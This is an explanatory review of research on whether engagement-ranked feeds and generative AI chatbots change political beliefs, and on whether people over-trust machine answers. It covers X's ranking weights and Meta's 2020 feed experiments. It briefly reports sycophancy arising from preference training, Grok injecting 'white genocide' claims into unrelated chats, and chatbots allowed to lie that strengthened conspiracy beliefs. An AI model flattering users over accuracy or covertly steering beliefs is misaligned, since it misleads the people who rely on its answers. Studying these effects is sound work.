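# How engagement-ranked feeds and generative AI shape beliefs, and when people trust machine answers

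## How feeds choose posts, how AI systems answer, and how belief change is measured

An engagement-ranked feed is a personalised list of posts ordered by the predicted chance that the user will like, reply to, share or keep watching them. Most large social media platforms open on one. The older chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to produce text, and is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Search engines also use LLMs to write AI search answers, which draw on retrieved pages and appear above or instead of the list of links.

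Feeds and chatbots choose or write a good deal of what people read. A quarter of US adults name social media as their primary source of news, and half get news there at least sometimes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Researchers want to know whether feeds and chatbots change what people believe, and whether people trust a machine's answers more or less than the answers deserve. Both questions are easier to follow with some idea of how these systems produce what appears on the screen and what a reported effect means.

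### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

No platform can score every post for every user, so the first step is to gather a shortlist. X, formerly Twitter, is the best example because it is the only major social network to have opened parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X's notes on the code (2026) describe two sources of candidate posts. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches everyone else's posts for ones that fit the user's past behaviour. A model turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

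A second model takes the shortlist and estimates, for each post, the probability that this particular user will perform each of fifteen actions. Most of them are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking or lingering over the post. Four are signs of dislike: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that the company sets, and adds up the results:

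score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

or, in symbols, score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ. After some adjustments, the feed shows the posts in order of score.

The choice of weights can decide which post ranks highest. In the spring of 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, calculated from the published file that a like counted half as much as a repost, a reply as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75. His post is quoted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter revised the file soon afterwards,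 so these numbers describe the weights only at that time.

One invented post is a photograph of a rescued dog, which many people like but few discuss. Another says that all dog owners are selfish. The table gives made-up probabilities for one user and the resulting scores if a repost has a weight of 1.

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with the 2023 weights | Score with the August 2026 weights |
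|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.114 | 0.07 |
| Attack on dog owners | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0.56 | 0.12 |

With the 2023 weights, the photograph scores 0.5 × 0.10 for likes, 1 × 0.01 for reposts and 27 × 0.002 for replies, or 0.114 in all. The attack scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.56. The user is five times as likely to like the photograph, but the attack scores nearly five times as high, almost entirely because of replies, which count the same whether they are furious or friendly.

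By August 2026 X had cut the weight of a reply to 5. The attack still ranks higher than the photograph, but by a smaller margin. The order reverses if the user has a 0.2% chance of pressing "not interested" on the attack and a 0.05% chance of doing so on the photograph. That action had a weight of −43.2 that month, so the attack's score drops to about 0.034 and the photograph's to about 0.048.

Something like the first half of this example happened on X. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in an August 2026 post that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that draw attention by making people angry (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). As a remedy, he described multiplying the reply prediction by 15 when the post comes from a friend, which leaves provocative posts from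 strangers relatively lower in the feed.

### What X has published since 2023

X replaced its older ranking system with one built around a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies LLMs, and released code for it on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) records. The weights themselves followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them:

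| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

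The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have already done, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X's developers added an explanation the next day, noting that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Without a very large negative weight, such a rare event would barely affect the score.

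After calculating the weighted sum, X makes further adjustments. It halves the score of an author's second post in the same feed and reduces the scores of later ones further, to no less than a quarter of their original value. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and another program rearranges the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. The system can also help small accounts by lifting a new post with few views to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

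Weights also go out of date quickly, and a single weight means little without the others. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of Claude, put the "not interested" weight at −55.72 at the start of December 2026. Mick presented this as a harsher penalty. But measured in likes, the penalty had fallen since August, from about 86 to about 79, because the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708.

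Language models enter this system in two ways. The ranker borrows its design from Grok-1, an LLM made by X's sister company xAI, but it works on sequences of the user's likes, replies and shares. X says it removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, so the network learns this from engagement histories. Separately, classifiers sort posts by topic and check for spam and policy violations. These classifiers can now affect ranking. According to Mick, a Grok-based spam check labels posts that seem to fish for replies. X says predicted replies to a labeled post no longer count toward its score, but Mick could not confirm that X had turned this feature on.

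Published code is limited evidence, however, because the rankings depend on what a model has learned from records of users' behaviour, and a platform cannot release those records without violating users' privacy. Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that data affect rankings far more than code does, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The 2026 releases go further than the one Narayanan examined because they include a small pre-trained ranker and, since August, the code X uses to train and run the full ranker. They still do not show why a given person saw a given post or how the feed affected that person. To find out, researchers have to record real feeds and run experiments.

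### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, they train a neural network to predict text. They split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained model gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a small one, since people write that too.

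To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This first stage doesn't check sentences against the world, so the model gets facts right to the extent that the truth is also the most likely continuation. This is very often true of well-documented subjects and less often of obscure ones, but the prose is equally fluent in both cases.

A model at this stage continues documents, and may well follow a question with more questions. The second stage, post-training, shapes how it answers, often by rewarding replies that people prefer. Typically the developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Then they collect comparisons: the model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The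 usual assumption links scores to choices by the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Without that penalty, the chatbot learns to produce odd answers that score well only because the scoring is imperfect.

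The weakness of this method is that raters can tell whether an answer is clear, polite and complete, but may need an hour to find out whether it is true. A rater who does not check will reward an answer that merely sounds right or one that agrees with them. Rewarding agreement is the root of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers therefore also use rewards that do not depend on human ratings, e.g. for mathematical answers that a program can check or for code that passes its tests. Such checks are harder to devise for questions about immigration or diet.

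Besides the user's last question, the finished chatbot's input includes instructions from the company that runs it, the conversation so far and, in many products, stored notes about the user. Two people who ask the same question in different words, or after different conversations, can get different answers.

### From retrieved pages to an AI search answer

AI search combines a language model with a search engine. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, retrieves matching pages, and selects passages from them. It places these passages in the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer that draws on them. Either the model inserts citation markers as it writes, or a separate step adds citations by matching finished sentences to passages.

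This arrangement lets a model answer questions about events that happened after its training, and gives the reader sources to check. Errors can enter at every step. The search may return a poor page, or the model may misread a good one or fill a gap with something from its training. A citation can also point to a page that is about the right subject but does not support the sentence, so readers have to open the page to check the claim.

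Companies tune both feeds and chatbots on how people respond, but they use different kinds of response. A feed predicts what one user will do next with one post, and updates that prediction as the user scrolls. Preference training for chatbots mostly pools many people's judgements into a single model that serves everyone, although the model then adapts to each person during the conversation. The larger difference is that a chatbot writes its own words, whereas a feed selects what other people have written and influences users through what it shows and leaves out. A chatbot can also answer an objection as soon as the user raises it, and its answers have no author whose record the user might know. AI search answers fall somewhere between the two, because the system selects other people's pages and then rewords them.

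### Measuring a change of belief

People who use an engagement-ranked feed may differ from people who avoid it in age, politics or time spent online, and these differences may explain why their opinions differ, even if the feed has no effect. Researchers can address this problem by assigning people to feeds at random. The groups then start out alike on average, so if their opinions later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference.

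In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X. They recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to the engagement-ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Among the 1,206 who had used the chronological feed before the study, 76.8% of those who stayed on it were using X at least as much as before, compared with 82.1% of those who moved to the engagement-ranked feed. The researchers report the difference between these shares as 5.2 percentage points. (Relative to 76.8%, the increase is about 7%, and news reports often confuse the two measures.) The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.7 to 9.7 points, so the engagement-ranked feed probably increased use, but the size of the increase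 is uncertain.

Because opinions are rarely yes or no, surveys ask people to place themselves on a scale, and researchers often average several questions into an index. To compare indices with different scales, they express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out answers are. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an effect of 0.03 SD to about the 51st. These effects are averages, so 0.03 SD could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that three people in a hundred shifted by a full SD and the rest didn't change.

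Researchers measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other, with a "feeling thermometer". People rate each party from 0 to 100, and the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. The result measures feelings, which can change even when people's beliefs about facts do not. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment with altered feeds in which the thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees and an index combining the thermometer with questions about social distance fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The two figures describe much the same change, although the first sounds larger.

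Participants do not always use the feed they are assigned. In the X experiment, about 85% said they had kept to theirs always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% in data from a browser extension that some of them installed. Leaving out the others would undo the randomisation, because people who ignore instructions may differ from people who follow them. Researchers therefore report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not each person received the treatment. It usually understates the treatment's effect on those who take it. If 85% of each group had used the assigned feed and 15% the other one, the groups would differ by 70 percentage points in actual use, and an intention-to-treat effect of 5.2 points would imply an effect of 5.2 / 0.70, or about 7.4 points, among people whose feed the assignment changed. Uneven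 dropout can also distort the comparison. In the X experiment, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds left the study, against 20.9% of the rest. Gauthier and colleagues tested whether this could explain their results and concluded that it did not.

Exposure is what appeared on someone's screen, and researchers can record it directly. In the X experiment, the extension saved the first 100 posts in a participant's feed. Belief is what the person holds to be true, and researchers can only ask about it in surveys. People may scroll past the false claims in their feeds or laugh at them, so a finding about exposure is at most a reason to look for an effect on belief.

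Studies of machine answers also measure trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. Reliance means acting on or adopting a machine's answer. The two can diverge. For example, many people complain about their navigation app but still follow its directions. People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is using a machine's output as a substitute for one's own checking, and so following its errors or missing what it omits. Algorithm aversion is giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, often after seeing it make a mistake.

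A high rate of reliance is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, a user who adopts every answer also gets 90 right. A second user adopts only 80 answers, 79 of them correct, and works out the other 20 alone. This user is much better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes, but scores higher than the first only by getting at least 12 of those 20 right. An experiment that recorded only how often each user accepted the chatbot's answers would measure neither their ability to spot mistakes nor their final scores.

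## The main views on machine influence and machine trust

Researchers disagree about how much feeds and AI systems change what people believe, and about whether people trust machine answers too much or too little. These disputes are separate because people can copy an answer, such as a tax deadline, without changing their convictions. A person can therefore think that chatbots rarely change anyone's politics and also that people copy wrong answers from them far too readily.

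There are three main views on influence. According to the strong-influence view, feeds and AI systems substantially change what people believe. According to the limited-effects view, such changes are small in ordinary use because exposure is rare and people resist or avoid persuasion. According to the informing view, conversational AI can make beliefs more accurate on balance, provided that someone makes sure what it says is true.

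### The case for strong influence

The older version of the case is about feeds. It holds that platforms recommend whatever will keep users engaged, and so show people more inflammatory and like-minded posts, which are more engaging than average. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) set out this argument in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, but reject it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci concluded in a 2018 column for *The New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". In *The Atlantic* in 2022, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed the large platforms for dissolving the trust and shared stories that had held American democracy together. He thought they had done so unwittingly, and the argument does not require bad intentions. A formula that gives replies a high weight will rank an attack on dog owners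 above a photograph of a rescued dog if the attack draws more replies, whatever its designers intended.

Whether feeds show people more inflammatory posts is a separate question from whether those posts change minds. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues review the literature and argue that misinformation is a nontrivial part of what people encounter and can change their beliefs, decisions and behaviour. They call the opposing view the "minimizing position" and worry that policymakers will take it as a justification for doing nothing.

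A chatbot can hold a million conversations at once and fit each to the listener, while a canvasser can talk to only one voter at a time. Jacob Teeny, who studies persuasion at Northwestern University, calls this the "industrialization of influence" in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*. Chatbots also seem to be persuasive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The remaining question, according to a passage that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in *Import AI 462* (2026), is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability.

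One concern is whose interests chatbots serve, since a handful of companies run the ones that most people use, and each can change its chatbot's instructions overnight without telling anyone. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) open *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with this episode, although their conclusion is closer to the view that AI has little influence on people's beliefs. Grok's users noticed the change at once, but they might never notice if a chatbot merely preferred some sources to others. The newsletter *Believe Me* sees the main danger as people not knowing whether the system that informs them is an honest broker.

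Companies may also influence users without meaning to. A sycophantic chatbot may confirm one user's fear of vaccines and another's contempt for people who have that fear.

Almost all of these premises are empirical. Researchers can measure whether ranking increases exposure to inflammatory posts, whether exposure changes beliefs, and whether chatbots persuade better than people do. The claim that companies will abuse their position is a forecast based on their incentives, and researchers can test only what would happen if they did. There is also a moral premise, since many people would object to secret attempts to steer beliefs even if hardly anyone changed their mind.

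The debate about persuasion leaves out another kind of influence, which is changing what people talk about. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, report that Russian influence operations now aim for this and rarely try to change what people believe. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whom Jackson interviewed, tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. A campaign that leads many people to look up a made-up scandal has had some effect even if none of them believes it, and a survey of beliefs would miss that effect.

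### The case for limited effects

The limited-effects view is compatible with chatbots being persuasive. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, accepts the experiments showing that they can be. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view the person already holds is harder still.

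A hypothetical example shows why attention matters. Suppose that a persuasive conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that one user in fifty has such a conversation in a year. The average user then moves by 0.2 points. Doubling either the effect of each conversation or the number of people who have one would raise the average to 0.4. If few people want to discuss politics with a chatbot, even a very persuasive one will have little effect on public opinion.

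Simon and Altay (2025) state this view most fully in *Don't Panic Yet*. They argue that the common fear that AI will flood elections with falsehoods rests on three premises: AI helps people produce misinformation more than reliable information, the misinformation reaches an audience, and the audience finds it persuasive. They grant the first for the sake of argument and dispute the other two. Voters already see more messages than they can take in, and most get their news from a few sources they trust. The internet also holds plenty of misinformation that hardly anyone reads. People who consume a lot of misinformation usually seek it out, so producing more will not create more readers.

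Simon and Altay argue that more realistic fakes also change little, because people judge a video largely by who shares it. A poor phone video from the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary social media user, and AI can do little to improve that user's reputation. Simon, Altay and Mercier had already made a similar argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), the year after ChatGPT appeared.

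A long record of disappointing results in mass persuasion supports this. Communication researchers long ago gave up the model of the media as a hypodermic needle that injects opinions into a passive public. Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. People come to an election with party loyalties, often formed early in life, and with their own friends and interests, so a new fact may correct a mistaken belief without changing their vote.

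Simon and Altay also suggest why so many people believe in strong effects. People generally think others are more easily fooled than they are, and each new medium sets off a new panic. Even if this is right, a fear that has a psychological explanation can still be justified, so the argument has to rest on the evidence about exposure and persuasion.

Budak and colleagues review the evidence on feeds and identify three popular misperceptions: that the average user sees a lot of false and extreme content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarization. They conclude that most of the exposure is among a small minority with strong motives to seek out such content. One of them, David Rothschild, told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up on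 Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

They still think that false and extreme content can do serious harm among the few who consume a lot of it, and they want to hold platforms accountable for that. They also acknowledge that most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that effects may be larger where reliable news is scarce. Another difficulty is that a feed learns from users' past behavior, which depended partly on what the feed had shown them. This makes it hard for researchers to tell how much of a person's taste for extreme content existed before they used the feed.

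Velez and colleagues answer the worry about ownership by arguing that a company that wants to steer its users secretly has to wait for suitable openings and then be brief. If it raises politics more often or argues harder, users are more likely to notice and leave, and outsiders can detect the change by testing the chatbot's answers. Their eight-week field experiment supports this reasoning. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well outside the laboratory as inside it, some trace should have appeared in the 2026 US midterm elections, but Tadepalli found none. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody knows how the same elections would have gone without AI.

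The main premises here are empirical too, but they could become less true. Exposure is low partly because few people now ask chatbots about politics, and Velez and colleagues expect that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots in more of their daily lives. Calling an effect "small" also involves judgement. In an election with five million voters, getting one voter in 200 to switch sides changes the margin by 50,000 votes, and a political scientist and the losing candidate could reasonably disagree about whether that is small.

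### The case that AI can inform

The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand are the best-known supporters of the informing view, mainly because of their 2024 experiments in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They suspect that many believers have never heard a good answer to the particular evidence that convinced them. Their view differs from a common explanation that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs, such as the wish to feel in control, and that facts are therefore useless against them.

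A chatbot can address the specific evidence that a person finds convincing, which a leaflet may not cover. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were faked may be impressed by film of the flag appearing to wave, and a general article about the space programme may not mention the flag. A chatbot can explain that the astronauts were twisting the pole, that a rod along the top held the cloth out, and that the cloth kept swinging for longer because there was no air to slow it. If the person then brings up the missing stars in the photographs, the chatbot can explain those too, and it can keep answering further objections.

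The view depends on people responding more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which supporters of the limited-effects view also believe. Simon and Altay argue that people are not gullible, and conclude that mass persuasion is difficult. Both conclusions can be right, since a campaign advertisement rarely gives voters evidence they lacked, whereas a good conversation may provide a lot of it.

The informing view also depends on the chatbot being accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Costello and Pennycook, with Rand and others, found that chatbots with permission to lie could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Instructing the chatbots to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Researchers can test whether such an instruction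 works, but they cannot test in advance whether companies will keep it in place when a government or a large customer wants something else. The informing view therefore faces the same uncertainty about ownership as the strong-influence view.

Finally, people with mistaken beliefs have to be willing to talk to the chatbot. Participants in these experiments were paid to do so. Simon and Altay point out that conspiracy theorists widely distrust Wikipedia as politically biased, and both researchers expect LLMs to get the same reputation.

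### The case that people trust machines too easily

The second dispute is older than chatbots. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, took it up through their work on aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating a job leaves the operator to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. She also noted that the skills needed to handle a failure fade from lack of use. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called excessive reliance on a machine "misuse". Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka also studied automation bias in the 1990s, including among pilots.

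It can be reasonable to stop checking a machine's answers. If a machine is right 99 times out of 100 and each check takes three minutes, a user who checks everything will spend five hours to find one mistake. That is a waste of time for the release date of a film, but not for the dose of a medicine. However, people who get used to not checking film dates may also stop checking doses.

The problem may be worse with chatbots than with autopilots. A human adviser who is unsure may hesitate, and a badly informed website often looks amateurish. An LLM's prose has no such warning signs, so readers who take good writing as a sign of knowledge will trust its errors too. People often ask because they don't know the subject, which makes mistakes hard for them to spot. Citations may make this worse if they reassure readers who don't open them. A feeling of trust is also little protection against being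 misled. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those whose chatbot had argued against one.

The argument that people rely on chatbots too much rests on three empirical premises: people take fluency as a sign of accuracy, fluent answers are often wrong, and people seldom check them. But to show that the argument is right, researchers would also need to know how many mistakes people would have made using only their memory or the first website that came up.

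### The case that people are selective or too distrustful

Another line of research began with the complaint that people trust machines too little. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the forecasts of trained clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly every case. Many professionals continued to prefer their own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this problem in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who saw an algorithm and a human forecaster both make mistakes lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly, and so passed up the more accurate forecasts.

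Simon and Altay extend this to information in general. They cite research in which people gave too much weight to their own opinions and too little to what others told them, and research in which people recognised false news well but were too sceptical of true news. On this account, people lose more by ignoring good information than by believing bad information. Surveys also suggest that people are wary of AI. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics, and 7% used it for this.

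But such surveys measure attitudes to AI in general, and may be a poor guide to how much people rely on a familiar product. Participants in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues came to trust the assistant they were using more than they trusted AI in general. People are not always averse to algorithms, either. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These results support the more moderate claim that people adjust their trust to the subject, the source and their own experience.

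Whether people give a machine's advice too little weight is an empirical question, but the answer depends on how accurate the machine is. Distrust that was sensible toward a chatbot in 2023 may be excessive toward a much better one today. The answer also depends on the task, since one person may trust a chatbot too much on medicine and too little on arithmetic. Parasuraman and Riley allowed for both mistakes by pairing misuse with "disuse", the neglect of a machine that would have helped. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which mistake is more common and which is worse, and the second question is partly one of values.

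How much people trust machine answers also matters for the dispute about influence, because distrust limits the influence of honest and dishonest chatbots alike. Simon and Altay expect that as LLMs become more accurate, they will gain some of the trust people now give to experts. That would remove one of the barriers on which the limited-effects view relies.

### The questions in dispute

The evidence bears on nine questions:

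1. Does switching a feed's ranking algorithm on or off change political views? It should if Tufekci and Haidt are right about engagement. Budak and colleagues expect little change, because they think that feeds mostly reflect what users already want.
2. Does changing what a feed rewards change its users? If the pursuit of engagement makes people more hostile, a feed that rewards something else should make them less so.
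3. How much false or unsupported information do feeds and AI answers deliver? The limited-effects view requires the amount that most people see to be small.
4. How far does a conversation with an AI move opinions, and why? Teeny emphasises tailoring to the individual, while Costello, Pennycook and Rand emphasise evidence.
5. Does AI persuasion favour the truth? If a chatbot can argue equally well for a falsehood, its effect on beliefs depends on whoever gives it instructions.
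6. What happens when a chatbot agrees with its user or leans one way? This is the form of influence most likely to occur without anyone intending it.
7. Does AI persuasion carry over into ordinary use? Simon and Velez and colleagues accept the laboratory results but doubt that they do.
8. How often do people accept wrong answers from machines? Human-factors researchers would expect it to happen often, especially when the machine is usually right.
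9. What makes people trust or discount a machine's answer? If people respond to accuracy, better machines will earn more trust. If they respond to fluency, a machine can gain trust without getting any better.

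## Whether switching a ranking algorithm on or off changes political views

The most direct test of how a ranking algorithm affects people's politics is to turn it off for some users and compare them with users who keep it. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this during the 2020 US presidential election and found no change in political attitudes. Three years later, an experiment on X turned the algorithm off for some people who had been using it and on for some who had not. Turning it on moved people's opinions to the right, but turning it off did not change opinions.

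### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw a chronological feed, while the others kept the usual engagement-ranked one. The researchers expected the chronological feed to make people less polarized.

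Switching to a chronological feed changed what users did and saw. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), they spent much less time on both platforms, and some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. The share from sources on the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%, so more came from sources in between. Uncivil content dropped by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

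None of this had a detectable effect on attitudes. Over the three months, the groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, polarization on policy issues, political knowledge or self-reported voting.

The same project changed Facebook feeds in other ways, with similar results. One experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. These users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes did not change. Andrew Guess, who led the study, attributes the loss of knowledge to the fact that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones (Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023)). The loss was clear among participants, but Iyer notes that it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once the researchers weighted the results to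 represent Facebook users in general.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) lowered the ranking of all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups for some of their 23,377 participants. Such content made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of the eight measures of political attitudes and beliefs changed, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% and also found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of content from those sources.

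Meta's involvement is a reason to be suspicious of the studies. Under the project's terms, Meta could reject a research question only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it could not block publication. The academics took no money from the company. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who was the project's independent rapporteur, judged the studies rigorous and transparent. But he also concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer reports.

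### Meta's emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, published a year after the original study, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised the more specific objection that the feed used for comparison had changed during the experiment. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the 2020 election, some of them meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned these measures.

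Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November, and stayed lower until early March. The experiment overlapped with that period for seven weeks. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalently, more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feed). The emergency measures, which Meta later withdrew, may therefore account for a considerable part of that gap.

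The two percentages are not directly comparable because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, whereas Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts with at least two reports against them. The exact start dates of most of the 63 measures are also not public. Even so, the editors of *Science*, which had published the experiment, thought the objection serious enough to write an editorial about it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

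Guess and colleagues answer that their original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues do not think this caveat is enough, because the system changed partway through the experiment. They are right that readers needed to know about the change. Budak and colleagues, for example, had cited the experiment to argue that algorithms do little to expose people to harmful content, but results from an algorithm under emergency restrictions are poor evidence for that.

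The objection is weaker against the finding on attitudes. In the experiments on like-minded and untrustworthy sources, the groups still saw very different content while the measures were in force, and their attitudes did not diverge. The experiment on the engagement-ranked feed may still have missed some harm that the ordinary version does, if Meta had toned it down.

### Why switching off can miss an effect

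Participants in all these experiments had already been using an engagement-ranked feed when the study began, often for years, which is a limitation unrelated to Meta's conduct.

Suppose the feed has led a user to follow 30 political campaigners in addition to 70 friends. Researchers then move this user to a chronological feed, which still draws on the same 100 accounts. A similar user in the control group keeps the engagement-ranked feed and also still sees posts from the campaigners. Even if the campaigners greatly changed both users' opinions before the study, the difference between the groups will be close to zero.

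Opinions can also last without reinforcement. A person whom the feed has persuaded that crime is rising does not forget this when the posts are reordered. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that reducing like-minded content might not lower polarization as much as adding more would raise it, and that their design could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. But their results did not differ for people who had joined Facebook more recently, which is weak evidence against the effects building up slowly over the years.

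Other people's feeds also affect participants. Someone with a chronological feed still sees what friends share, and those friends choose from what the algorithm has shown them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials work well for outcomes that arise separately in each person, such as the effect of a pill, but are less suited to studying a society's polarization, which arises partly from how people respond to one another. If angry posts win attention, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and moving a few thousand users to another feed does not remove that incentive.

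The Meta experiments could not have detected a change in people's views that feeds had already caused, but this limitation is not evidence that such a change occurred. The experiments do indicate that a few months of chronological feeds would not have made American Facebook users less polarized. To learn how the algorithm affects people when they start using it, researchers have to switch it on.

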